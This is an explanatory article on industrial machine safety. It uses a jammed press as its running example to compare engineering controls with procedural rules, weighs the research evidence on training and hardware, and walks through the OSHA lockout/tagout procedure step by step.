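# Engineering controls and procedural rules in machine safety: lockout/tagout, interlocks, dead-man switches and why they are defeated

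## How machines injure people and the kinds of protection against it

Machine safety is the part of engineering and workplace law that deals with injuries from powered equipment such as presses, conveyors, saws, cranes and trains. The two broad kinds of protection are engineering controls and procedural rules. An engineering control is a physical or technical feature, such as a steel cover over a pair of gears, that prevents or limits harm without anyone having to remember a rule. A procedural rule is an instruction, such as "switch off before cleaning", that protects only when a person follows it. Safety engineers class procedural rules, together with training and warnings, as administrative controls. Much of the field's practical work is choosing between the two kinds and keeping engineering controls in place once people find them in the way.

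### A press with a jammed workpiece

A press shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die, the block that gives the part its form. Suppose a sheet has jammed in the die and the slide has stopped above it. If the slide comes down while the operator is reaching in to pull the sheet free, it will crush her hand.

A stopped machine can move for several reasons. In ISO 12100, the international standard for machine design, this is called unexpected start-up. The causes listed in *Safety of machinery* (2012), Standards Malaysia's identical national edition of the standard, all apply to the press. A fault in the control system can trigger a start command. The operator's elbow can hit the start control, or the freed sheet can trip a sensor and make the machine resume its cycle. Power can return after a cut. Gravity alone can bring the slide down. On a hydraulic press, fluid can also stay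 under pressure after someone disconnects the supply. Safety engineers group all of these under hazardous energy, meaning electrical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, thermal or other energy whose unexpected release can injure a person.

The most thorough way to protect the operator's hand is to design the machine without a crushing point. Under ISO 12100, a designer can narrow the gap between moving parts until no part of the body fits, or widen it until a hand can enter safely. A press has to close on its work, so widening the gap is usually impractical, but a slot that admits the sheet and not a finger sometimes works. The designer can also make the equipment more reliable, so that it jams less often and needs fewer interventions. Automatic feeding keeps hands away during normal running, but the standard includes a caution that it can create danger when someone has to correct a fault,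 as the operator does here.

Failing that, the manufacturer can screw a fixed guard, removable only with a tool, over the die. Or it can fit a hinged guard with an interlock, a device that prevents a hazardous function unless a stated condition holds. Here, the slide cannot run unless the guard is closed, and opening the guard in mid-stroke triggers a stop. The operator can also use lockout, which means turning off the supply at its main switch, padlocking the switch in the off position and keeping the key. The remaining measures are a sign on the frame telling people to keep their hands clear and a training course on how to clear a jam.

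### How safety engineers rank the measures

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks protective measures in five levels known as the hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* puts them in this order (the press examples are added):

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The factory changes the product so that it needs no pressed part.
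2. Substitution swaps in something safer. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) has the example of a process that uses less force or speed.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching the worker. The guard and the interlock belong here.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, limits on access or slower line speeds.
5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears. Gloves help against the sharp edges of the sheet and do next to nothing against the slide.

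NIOSH ranks the controls in this order because the upper three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

ISO 12100 has a shorter ranking for machine designers, called the three-step method. Step 1 is inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk through features of the machine itself, such as its shape, force and speed, without guards. Step 2 is safeguarding, which uses guards and protective devices such as interlocks, plus complementary measures such as emergency stops. Step 3 is information for use, which includes warnings, operating procedures and the training users need. Designers must take the steps in that order and may not use information in place of either of the others. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery, 2020) gives the same sequence for consumer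 products: design out, guard, warn.

ISO 12100 is written for machine designers, while NIOSH's list includes measures available to employers, who cannot easily redesign a press they already own. ISO 12100 leaves employers' measures (supervision, work permits, protective equipment, training) outside its scope and notes that there is no hierarchy among them. NIOSH does rank them, placing administrative controls above protective equipment.

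The ranking has roots in both injury research and occupational hygiene. Jensen's *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* traces the injury research to William Haddon, who published ten strategies against "energy damage" in 1973, and W. G. Johnson, who published twelve in 1975. Both men looked for every point at which someone could interrupt the path of energy from a source to a body. Johnson's list began with limiting the energy, while Haddon's began with not creating the hazard, which became today's top level. In occupational hygiene, NIOSH set out an "ordered hierarchy" for hazardous substances in 1983: contain emissions at the source, then clear them from the path to the worker, and only then put a barrier on the worker. By 1985 the idea was familiar enough for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to give it a chapter in *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*.

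ISO 12100 bases the order of protective measures on experience: even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated, and users may not follow information, whereas a property built into the machine is likely to stay effective. Jensen ranks administrative measures low on the grounds that humans are less reliable than engineering. Both justifications are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how much better one level is than the next.

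Jensen also objects to using a single list, because it is based on the assumption that every category is more effective than the one below it. His alternative has only three priorities (eliminate, engineer, administer) and leaves the strategies within each priority unranked. In his example of a noisy room, neither a sign on the door nor a box of earplugs protects anyone's hearing by itself, but combining them with training in how to use the earplugs and an enforced rule may help a fair amount. His argument seems right for the lower levels and agrees with the note in ISO 12100, but it does not change the main division between engineering controls and everything that depends on behaviour.

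That division looks likely to remain in the revised ISO 12100 too. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the software vendor IBF Solutions, reports that two drafts of the new edition failed in ballots and that a third appeared in August 2026 with the three-step diagram unchanged. DIN, the German standards body, gave the public until 14 September to comment (*Safety of machinery*, 2026).

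### What has to happen at the moment of error

A physical safeguard works at the moment of error without the person's cooperation, while a rule needs that cooperation every time. Suppose an operator reaches for a jam while the press is live. If a working interlock covers the die, opening the guard stops the slide before she reaches in. If the only protection is a rule against reaching in, she has no protection once she breaks it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a training chart from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, makes a similar distinction between engineering controls, which require a physical change to the workplace, and the measures below them, which require somebody to do something or wear something.

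A procedure that protects an operator only if she follows it every time can leave her exposed even if she rarely lapses. Suppose she clears five jams a shift over 220 shifts, or 1,100 a year (the figures are invented). If she isolates the press 99 times in 100, she still puts her hand under a live slide 11 times a year. If she isolates it 999 times in 1,000, that falls to about once a year. Interlocks fail too, but a control system can check its own switches and relays, and ISO 12100 describes automatic monitoring that finds a fault before the safeguard is next needed. An employer has few ways to detect a lapse of attention before the operator's hand is in the die. The standard therefore requires designers to treat measures based on attention, correct behaviour, skill or training as relatively unreliable compared with proven technical ones.

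Few protective measures are purely engineering or purely procedural, and authorities disagree about where lockout belongs. Jensen lists it among engineering strategies, under "avoid releasing the hazard", while the N.C. Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* lists it among administrative controls. Both are partly right, because the padlock physically holds the switch, but someone has to decide to fit it. Tagout is nearly all procedure, since the warning tag attached to the switch doesn't physically hold it, though Jensen puts it in the same entry as lockout.

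A fixed guard also depends on people, because it works only if whoever last took it off put it back. ISO 12100 states that a more frequent need for access "inevitably leads to the fixed guard not being replaced", and that the designer must then choose something else, such as an interlocked movable guard or a sensor that detects a person.

Comparing protections by how many human acts they need, and how often, is often more useful than comparing them by category. A gap too narrow for a finger needs one correct decision by the designer. Someone must install an interlock correctly and then check it periodically, refit a fixed guard after each removal, and apply a lock for each job. A warning sign works only if the operator heeds it at each reach into the machine.

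### Slips, mistakes and violations

People fail to cooperate with protective measures in different ways, and the measures do not handle them all equally well. *Human Error* (1990), by the British psychologist James Reason, sets out a widely used classification. A slip is an action that does not go as intended, as when an operator means to rest her foot on the floor but presses the pedal that starts the press stroke. A lapse is a closely related failure of memory, such as forgetting to turn off the supply. In a mistake, the action goes to plan but the plan is wrong. For example, the operator presses the stop button because she believes it also releases the hydraulic pressure. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, as when she knows she should isolate the press but reaches in anyway because she is behind on her quota. Violators seldom want an accident; they expect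 to avoid one and usually do.

Designers who follow ISO 12100 have to anticipate similar conduct, although the standard has no such taxonomy. Its examples include lack of concentration, reflex reactions to a malfunction, taking the "line of least resistance", and pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances. Some of these are slips and some lead to violations. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the standard's term for use that the designer did not intend but could readily have predicted.

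Which errors a measure can stop follows largely from how it works:

| Measure on the press | Slips and lapses | Mistakes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crushing point | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them, unless someone rebuilds the machine |
| Fixed guard | Stops them while in place | Stops them while in place | Adds effort, since removal takes a tool |
| Interlocked guard | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them until someone bypasses the interlock |
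| Lockout | Blocks a stray start command once the lock is on; no help if the worker forgets the lock | No help if the worker isolates the wrong supply | No help if the worker skips it |
| Warning sign | May jog the memory; cannot halt a slip | Can correct a false belief | No physical effect |
| Training | Little effect on slips | Its main use | Helps only if it changes what people choose to do |

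Training can correct mistakes, such as a false belief about hydraulic pressure. It is poorly suited to preventing slips, which skilled people make during routine work, or violations, because violators already know the rule. How much training reduces injuries in practice has to be measured and cannot be inferred from this classification. Lockout is very effective against other people's errors, such as a colleague pressing start without seeing someone in the machine, but it depends entirely on the exposed worker's diligence beforehand.

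### When the safeguard itself stops working

A safeguard can stop protecting because a part fails or because a person disables it. Designers treat these as separate problems.

Fail-safe design protects people when parts fail by ensuring that foreseeable failures, such as loss of power, lead to the safe state. The basic method, given in ISO 12100, is to arrange the controls so that applying voltage or pressure starts a movement and removing it stops the movement. A broken wire or burst hose then has the same effect as a stop command. When power returns, the machine must not restart by itself if that could hurt someone. A relay that drops out when the current fails and stays out until someone presses start again is enough to prevent this.

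Some machines, however, are unsafe with everything switched off. A press slide held up by hydraulic pressure would fall if the pressure were lost, so the designer must provide another way to hold it up. Clamps must keep gripping, and power steering must keep working while the vehicle is moving. The method also has exceptions, such as high-voltage switchgear, where designers need other ways to be equally confident that the equipment will stop.

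Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective by removing, bridging, wedging or otherwise bypassing it. The term refers to deliberate acts unless the context indicates otherwise. Fail-safe design gives limited protection against defeat. If someone tapes down the switch on the press guard, the circuit has no electrical fault and sends the signal for a closed guard, so the slide runs with the guard open. The operator's safety then depends on following a rule instead of on the interlock.

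Designers share responsibility when workers defeat safeguards. ISO 12100 requires them to estimate the incentive to defeat a protective measure, for instance because it slows production or is hard to use, and to design guards that interfere with the work as little as possible. Unreliable safeguards are a further incentive. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) likewise warns that a barrier which impairs the job may encourage "work arounds". In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah had safety practitioners at four companies rate how likely workers were to bypass the safeguard for particular tasks. Practitioners rated unjamming a discharge conveyor inside an interlocked enclosure "High", the top rating, but the same practitioners rated weekly cleaning behind the same interlock only "Moderate". Pressing parts on a hydraulic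 press was rated "Significant", one step below "High". These ratings are practitioners' judgements, not counts of bypassed guards.

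## What rules, warnings and training achieve

When a press's interlock has been bypassed or was never fitted, the operator's safety depends on what she has read or learned. An "Isolate before reaching in" sign on the frame protects her only if she notices it, understands it, believes it, remembers it when a sheet jams, and acts on it.

A worker may not notice a warning sign because oil covers it, or because she has walked past it every day for two years. She may misunderstand it, taking "isolate" to mean pressing the stop button. She may stop believing it after watching colleagues reach into the machine hundreds of times without seeing anyone hurt. She may know the rule by heart but forget it while concentrating on a jam. Or she may remember it and reach in anyway because the main switch is at the far end of the line. The warning tag used in tagout likewise depends on everyone who comes to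 the switch noticing, understanding, believing, remembering and obeying it.

The losses at each step compound. To use invented figures, if the worker gets through each of the five steps 9 times in 10, the sign works 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Larger lettering helps only with the first step, and a clearer pictogram only with the second. Moving the switch next to the die would help with the last, but that is a change to the equipment.

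Safety campaigns can reach most workers without changing how most of them work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies, including one of a safety campaign with group rewards on a large bridge and tunnel project. Most workers there knew about the campaign, but only 10% said they had changed their working habits. The injury rate still fell by about 25%, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

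Rules can work very well when employers enforce the final penalty. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still broke the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The evidence is a simple series of rates from one workplace, but the drop is too large to ignore. It probably helped that a supervisor can see from across the shop whether someone is wearing goggles. It is much harder to check whether an operator isolated the press before reaching in.

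### A step skipped once in 1,000 tasks

Suppose the press jams ten times a shift, twice as often as in the earlier example. That makes 2,200 jams over a year of 220 shifts. If the operator forgets to isolate the press once in 1,000 jams on average, the expected number of skips is 2,200 × 0.001 = 2.2 a year. The chance of none in a year is 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one is about 89%.

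The 89% figure depends on skips being independent, meaning that forgetting at one jam makes forgetting at the next no more likely. The average of 2.2 skips a year holds without this assumption. In practice, lapses probably cluster on bad days. In the extreme case, the operator skips isolation at every jam in one shift out of 1,000 and never in the others. She still averages 2.2 skips a year, but the chance of any skip in a given year drops to about 20%. During a bad shift, she reaches into a live press ten times.

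A skip injures her only if the slide moves while her hand is inside. If that happens in one skip out of 1,000 (again an invented figure), she would expect one injury in about 450 years. A company with 1,000 such presses would expect about two injuries a year. She therefore concludes from her own experience that skipping is harmless, although the company's injury records show that it is not.

An error rate of one in 1,000 is close to the best that the best-known tables of human-error probability allow. Human-error probability is the chance that a person makes an error on a given task, and analysts of nuclear plants and other hazardous industries have published estimates of it. The tables belong to THERP, the technique for human error rate prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in draft in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.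 The final edition of 1983 puts the chance of omitting an item from a short written procedure at 1 in 1,000 if the worker ticks off each item properly, 3 in 1,000 without the ticks, and 5 in 100 if the worker should use the written procedure but doesn't. At 2,200 tasks a year, those rates give 2.2, 6.6 and 110 expected omissions. The lowest rate is unlikely to apply to a press operator clearing her tenth jam of the day, because she probably isn't using a checklist.

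HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, takes a different route. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then adjusts for conditions that make errors likelier. HEART's nominal figure for a routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill is 2 in 100, far worse than the THERP figure for a ticked checklist. The adjustment is

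assessed probability = nominal probability × [(m₁ − 1)p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)p₂ + 1] × …

where m is the largest multiplier for a condition and p is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give a maximum multiplier of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. If the operator's 1 in 1,000 holds on a calm day and time pressure applies at half strength, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. Her expected skips rise from 2.2 to about 13 a year.

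These numbers are better for comparing situations than for predicting what one person will do. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts, found only 180 with usable error data, and set the multipliers partly by expert judgement of the worst case. Both methods also deal mainly with unintended error. They largely exclude deliberately skipped steps, as when a worker isolates the press only if the supervisor is watching, so the real rate of skipped steps could be much higher than either method implies.

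### What studies of training found

Training can reduce some of these errors. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covered 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. It found strong evidence that training improves workers' safety behaviour but insufficient evidence that it affects symptoms, injuries or illness. The review recommended that employers continue training but warned them not to expect large effects on health.

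Dyreborg and colleagues, who searched the literature up to July 2015, report most of their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of injury with a safety measure in place divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference and, when injuries are rare, 0.5 means about half as many. Three studies of teaching, covering student nurses in China, hospital staff in Iran and commercial motorcyclists in Nigeria, gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.90. The 95% confidence interval, 0.56 to 1.46, is compatible with a large benefit or some harm.

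Much of this teaching was brief. The Chinese student nurses had an hour's lecture and a 20-minute video. In a US study of logging, workers watched one 14-minute video, and researchers saw no significant effect over eight years. A Swedish telephone company had better results when it gave one group of drivers nearly eight hours of practice in manoeuvring, skid control and driving while describing the hazards ahead aloud. Over the next two years, their odds ratio for accidents was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83). Another group met three times to discuss road-safety problems and what to do about them, and their odds ratio was similar, at 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77). A third group received talks, films and pamphlets, and their accidents rose, though not significantly (odds ratio 1.39).

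It may well be true that practice works and lectures don't, but the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian body where Robson led the review, says there is too little evidence to tell whether a single highly engaging session works better than a less engaging one. The drivers' discussions may also have worked partly because the company had agreed to follow up their suggestions.

"Insufficient evidence" is different from evidence of no effect. Injuries are rare, so a trial needs many workers to detect a reduction. Dyreborg and colleagues cite a survey in which 2.9% of workers in the European Union had an accident at work within a year. A trial would need roughly 12,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction from that level, and more if it assigned whole workplaces to each group. The Chinese study began with 56 students in one group and lost 22 of them.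 Training can also make people report injuries they would previously have ignored, which hides a real benefit.

Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety, Work Environment* (2024) found only three studies on young workers' safety, each of a different measure, and judged the evidence insufficient. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* (2026) is more positive. It includes a French study that followed 755 young workers and found that those who had received safety education at school had about half the injury rate of the others (rate ratio 0.51). But the study did not assign students to safety education at random, and schools that teach it may also send their students into safer jobs.

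Government rules and inspections have small effects. A US study that approximated a randomised trial found an odds ratio of 0.86 for injuries in the short term after an inspection, and a randomised trial in Ontario found 0.99. Legislators sometimes require training that has little evidence behind it, as Dyreborg and colleagues concluded about US rules for surface miners and for teenagers driving tractors on roads.

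### What training can do that hardware cannot

Hardware protects against the hazards its designer foresaw. An interlock on the die does not protect a technician who finds the slide creeping downwards with the power off, possibly because of a leaking valve that no procedure mentions. Only knowledge of the machine will help her work out what is holding the slide up, support it before going near, and recognise when the fault is beyond her. HEART also gives unfamiliar tasks a higher error multiplier than time pressure or distraction, and practice is the obvious way to make a task familiar.

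Some workplaces have no fixed machine to guard. Home-care aides work alone in clients' homes, which all differ, so an employer cannot engineer the hazards out in advance. *Healthy Aging Requires a Healthy Home Care Workforce* describes a randomised trial in which trained aides used ergonomic tools more and corrected more hazards in clients' homes. These are changes in behaviour, consistent with Robson's review, but behaviour is most of what an employer can influence in this job.

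Workers usually need training to use new hardware. The hospitals that had the most success with safer needles removed the old ones only after training staff to use the new ones.

### Tractors and needles

Two natural experiments show how much hardware can do about a well-understood hazard. In each, authorities or employers made a change for their own reasons, and researchers studied it afterwards.

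When a tractor rolls over, it can crush the driver. A rollover protective structure is a strong frame or cab that keeps a space around the driver's seat intact. It does not stop the tractor from rolling. Sweden required one on every new tractor from 1959 and extended the rule in 1965 to older tractors that employees drove. Crush-resistant cabs became mandatory on new tractors in 1970 and on all tractors in 1981. Farmers opposed the rules, but inspectors enforced them, and the share of protected tractors rose from 6% in the late 1950s to 93% in the late 1980s.

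Over the same period, rollover deaths fell from 12 to 0.2 per 100,000 tractors (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998, *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers*). That is a fall of about 98%, although the paper gives 93%. Many of the later tractors were reserve machines that farmers seldom drove, which lowers the rate per tractor without making driving safer. The rate per 100 million driving hours avoids this problem and fell just as steeply, from 25 to 0.3.

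Newer tractors also had a lower centre of gravity, drivers had more chances to learn how to avoid a rollover, and, as CDC notes, medical care may have improved. The early figures include forestry, which the later ones leave out. Comparing only tractors that rolled over avoids most of these problems. In US figures from CDC, 40% of the 250 people in rollovers without a protective structure died, compared with one of the 61 people with one. The person who died was not wearing a restraint and was thrown out of the protected space. Better stability or more careful driving could make rollovers rarer, but neither easily explains such a large difference in deaths among people whose tractors did roll over. Some of the difference may still come from which rollovers people reported.

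Needlestick injuries, in which a used needle pricks a health worker and may transmit a virus, are a smaller hazard repeated many times a day. Safety-engineered needles have a sheath or a retracting point. Dyreborg and colleagues describe several hospitals that introduced them, and the results varied with what happened to the old stock:

- One hospital replaced conventional needles and removed them after training its staff, and injuries fell by 51%.
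- Another did the same with the winged "butterfly" needles used for drawing blood, and the injury rate fell by 80%.
- An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safety syringes and needleless drips but left the older devices available. Injuries there fell by 22%.

These are separate hospitals with different devices, so the old stock may not account for the whole difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if some staff kept using the familiar needle. Similarly, when a US medical centre supplied mobile patient lifts, few staff adopted them and handling injuries did not fall.

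Needlestick injuries also fell nationally after a US law required safer devices (odds ratio 0.68, 0.66 to 0.70). Dyreborg and colleagues consider this the clearest result among the laws they reviewed, and note that the law required an engineering solution to a very specific problem.

### How well the evidence supports the ranking

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the hierarchy of controls. Their main odds ratio for engineering controls is 0.28 (0.10 to 0.75), far better than the 0.90 for teaching. Engineering controls probably do work better than teaching, but the comparison is much weaker than it appears from those two numbers.

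The 0.28 appears to come from only two studies, one of a safer disposal bin for needles and one of a safer knife for opening cartons. Pooling their results with the standard formula reproduces both the figure and its interval. The bin study contributed an odds ratio of 0.18, which counts only injuries involving the bins. The odds ratio for all sharps injuries in the same study was 0.85, which would have given a pooled result of about 0.84. Although counting only bin injuries is a fair way to test whether a bin works, it makes for an unfair comparison with a course meant to prevent needlesticks of every kind.

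A better test would put hardware and training up against the same hazard. Few studies allow that:

| Hazard | Training or discussion: odds ratio | Hardware: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts among young workers opening cartons | 15-minute session: 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12) | Safer knife: 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37) |
| Needlesticks on hospital wards (randomised) | One-hour interactive talk: 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31) | Safety needle: 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) |
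| Logging injuries in West Virginia | Eight hours' training for company representatives, plus site visits: 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27) | Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws: 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) |

Hardware looks better for cuts and logging, and the talk looks better for needlesticks. Only the effect of the logging machines was statistically significant, and it comes from a different study than the training figure beside it. Companies that could afford the machines may also have been safer in other ways. In a study of nail guns in house building, injuries per hour of use fell by 43% over four years as more carpenters were trained and more of the tools had a safer trigger. Each year the trigger prevented more injuries than the training did, although the overall trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

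Selection also complicates the comparison between devices and training. Engineers build a device once they know how an injury happens, whereas employers often give general training in the hope of reducing every kind of injury. Devices therefore tend to address the hazards that are easiest to prevent. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that many of the less effective behavioural programmes did not address specific hazards. Selection doesn't fully explain training's weaker results, though, because training on needlestick injuries was quite specific and still showed no significant effect.

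The pooled results give mixed support to the idea that hardware works best when nobody has to decide to use it. In the controlled studies, devices that work without such a decision had a strong pooled effect (0.31). In studies that tracked injuries over time, the averages were almost the same, at 0.58 for those devices and 0.55 for devices that need a decision. The contrast between hospitals that removed the old needles and the one that kept them is better support for the idea.

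The evidence supports the claim that, for a specific hazard with a known mechanism, a device people cannot easily avoid using usually works better than brief instruction. It doesn't show that every engineering control works better than every rule, so it doesn't support the full five-level ranking. The enforced eye-protection rule in Norway did better than most of the hardware in the review, even though it combined an administrative control with protective equipment, the two lowest levels of the hierarchy.

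Another objection, which would apply even if the trials were excellent, is risk compensation, the idea that people who feel protected take more risks and so lose some of the benefit. Non-fatal rollover injuries among Swedish farmers fell from 10 to 2.3 per 100,000 tractors with the new cabs. More reckless driving should have raised that rate, because more tractors would have rolled over and more drivers would have survived with injuries. This is only indirect evidence, since a good cab also lets some drivers walk away unhurt and unrecorded. After New York City issued its firefighters uniforms that protected the legs better, leg burns fell sharply. Burns to the head, which the new uniform did not cover, fell by 40%, although they should have become more common if firefighters had responded by going deeper into fires. The fires themselves may have been different, however.

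Neither case rules out compensation elsewhere. Compensation is most plausible where people notice the protection and gain something by relying on it. A farmer gains little from rolling a tractor, with or without a cab, but a press operator who trusts the interlock saves a walk to the main switch at every jam and may stop isolating the press altogether. While the interlock works, it still protects her far better than the sign would. If it fails or someone bypasses it, she is in danger because she no longer isolates the press out of habit.

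## Lockout and tagout

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, sets out the procedure that US employers must follow when someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Servicing includes cleaning, oiling and clearing jams as well as repairs. The rule took effect in January 1990. It does not cover construction, agriculture, maritime work, oil and gas drilling or power companies' generating plant.

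Under this procedure, protection alternates between hardware and human diligence several times in the course of one job.

### One job from preparation to removal

Suppose a technician has to replace a leaking valve that lets the slide of a hydraulic press creep downwards. An electric motor drives the press's pump, an accumulator (a vessel that stores oil under pressure) feeds its cylinder, and the slide is heavy. The rule sets the order in which she must work.

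**Preparation.** Before anyone switches the press off, the worker who will lock it out must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much of each, and how to control them. In this press, the energy comes from electricity, pressurised oil and the weight of the raised slide. Her employer must normally have a written procedure for the machine, and someone must tell the operator that the press is about to go out of service. This stage involves no physical safeguard, so she may overlook the accumulator if the procedure omits it.

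She shuts down the press in the normal way, using its own controls, so that stopping it does not create a new hazard. The press is now still, but nothing yet prevents it from starting unexpectedly.

**Isolation.** She opens the main switch, which puts a gap in the circuit between the supply and the motor. Under the rule, this switch is an energy-isolating device, meaning a mechanical device that physically prevents energy from getting through. Circuit breakers and line valves also qualify, but push buttons and selector switches do not, because they belong to the control circuit. She has to find every switch and valve that needs shutting off. One worker shut down a waste shredder to clear paper from it but left its feed conveyor running. The worker climbed onto the machine, fell onto the conveyor, was carried into the shredder and died. The case is one of seven in OSHA's *Control of Hazardous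 Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced and explained the rule.

**Locking.** She puts a padlock through the switch so that the handle cannot move, and keeps the key. The lock must identify her, be used for nothing else, and be strong enough that removing it without the key requires bolt cutters or a similar tool. Until she removes it, the lock protects her from other people's mistakes, even if they aren't paying attention. If she used a tag instead, she would attach it with a self-locking tie that holds against at least 50 pounds of force, but someone could still move the handle.

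**Stored energy.** The padlock doesn't release the pressure of the oil in the accumulator or hold up the slide. The technician has to bleed off the pressure and lower the slide or prop it on a solid block. The block is a physical barrier, but she has to remember to put it there. Two workers repairing a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, shut off the power and ten minutes later set a metal bar in place to turn the flywheel by hand. The flywheel was still moving, and they lost control of the bar, which flew across the workshop and killed a colleague watching from a ladder. Where pressure could build up again, the technician must keep checking it until the work is finished.

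**Verification.** Before the worker touches the valve, she must check that the isolation has worked. The usual way is to press the start button, confirm that nothing happens, return the controls to "off" and read the pressure gauge. If she has locked the switch of the neighbouring press by mistake, her own press will start while her hands are still outside it. Verification is the only step that can catch errors in all the earlier ones, but no hardware forces her to do it.

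**Work.** The lock needs no further attention while she replaces the valve. If she has to run the press to test the new valve, she must clear away tools and people, take off the lock, run the test, and then isolate and lock the press again. During the test, only the procedure protects the people nearby.

Before removing her lock, the worker checks that the press is intact, her tools are out and everyone is clear. She then removes the lock and tells the operator before the press starts. If she has gone home with the key, her employer may remove the lock only under a prepared procedure. The employer must confirm that she is not on site, make every reasonable effort to reach her, and make sure she knows the lock is gone before she resumes work. Whoever cuts off the lock relies on these checks to show that nobody is still inside the press.

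### One person, one lock, one key

A lock protects the technician because nobody else can take it off. Many companies express this as "one person, one lock, one key", meaning that everyone exposed to the hazard fits a personal lock and holds its only key. The United Auto Workers described the practice to OSHA during the rulemaking, and the chemical company Monsanto said it was its basic approach. Monsanto used tags only for low-hazard jobs where the worker controlled the energy source, such as work on a light switch.

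Under this arrangement, the person most at risk decides when the power may come back on. The locks also show how many people are still working on the machine. When two or three people service it, a hasp with several holes lets each person hang a lock on the same switch, which stays off until the last person removes theirs.

Larger jobs need too many locks if every worker locks every switch and valve. Six workers servicing a production line with 12 switches and valves (invented figures) would need 72 padlocks. With a group lockbox, the lead worker puts one lock on each of the 12 points and drops the keys into a box, and each of the six workers puts a personal lock on the box. This takes 18 padlocks, and the lead worker cannot get the keys until all six have removed their locks. Trapped-key systems, covered in the next section, build a similar dependence between keys and switches into the machine.

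The rule lets crews use a group method if it protects each worker as well as a personal lock would. One authorised employee must take responsibility for a set number of workers and have a way of knowing who is still exposed. If several crews are involved, someone must coordinate them, and there must be a procedure for handing over protection between shifts. Each worker keeps physical control over when the machine restarts. But five of the six workers depend on the lead worker having found all 12 points, whereas under individual locking each of them would have checked this separately.

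Lockout protects a worker only if the lock is fitted. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reproduces the report of a death in a ribbon blender, an industrial mixer with revolving blades. A worker was cleaning inside it when a supervisor started it from a remote panel. The supervisor could not see the worker and had assumed that a small switch on the mixer was open. If the power supply had been padlocked off, the supervisor could not have started the mixer.

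### What injured workers reported in 1980

Much of OSHA's case for the rule came from a survey of workers hurt while cleaning, repairing or unjamming equipment. The survey covered injuries in 25 states between August and November 1980, and 833 of the 1,285 workers who received a questionnaire replied. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Injuries Related to Servicing Equipment* (1981), 653 of those who replied, or 78%, had not turned the equipment off. Unjamming and cleaning each accounted for about 30% of the injuries. Most of the workers (84%) had done the same task before on the same or similar equipment.

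The bureau asked those who had left the equipment on for their reasons, and 592 answered. They could give more than one.

| Reason for not turning the equipment off | Workers | Share of 592 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not think it was necessary | 209 | 35% |
| Could not do the task with the equipment off | 209 | 35% |
| Would slow production or take too long | 112 | 19% |
| Company procedures did not require it | 69 | 12% |
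| Did not realise the power was on | 62 | 10% |
| Did not know how to | 8 | 1% |
| Other | 61 | 10% |

The answer "could not do the task" often meant that the task would have been harder with the machine off. Many workers who were hurt while cleaning rollers said that wiping across them as they turned was the most efficient way to do it. Most of the answers describe a belief that the job was safe enough or a choice to keep the machine running, and very few describe slips, so a reminder on the machine's frame would probably have changed little.

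Other answers help explain why people resisted such a quick precaution. Among workers whose machines could take a padlock, 86% said locking out would take two minutes or less. But of all those who answered a question about how long the task itself would have taken, 40% estimated less than two minutes. Locking out could easily double the time for a short job, and someone who clears ten jams a shift would face that delay each time.

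Of the 176 workers who had turned the machine off and explained what went wrong, 91 were hurt when someone turned it back on. In 56 of those cases, a co-worker did so without knowing that anyone was working on the machine. Another 39 workers were hurt by parts that were still coasting or that moved when a jam came free. A lock helps prevent the machine from being restarted during the work, and releasing stored energy helps prevent parts from moving after shutdown.

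Two workers were hurt even though they had locked out their machines. One had locked the wrong power line, and in the other case someone had spliced a second power line into the wiring beyond the lock. The bureau noted that neither worker had apparently tested the lockout before starting. Such a test is meant to catch a machine that still has power after it has been locked out.

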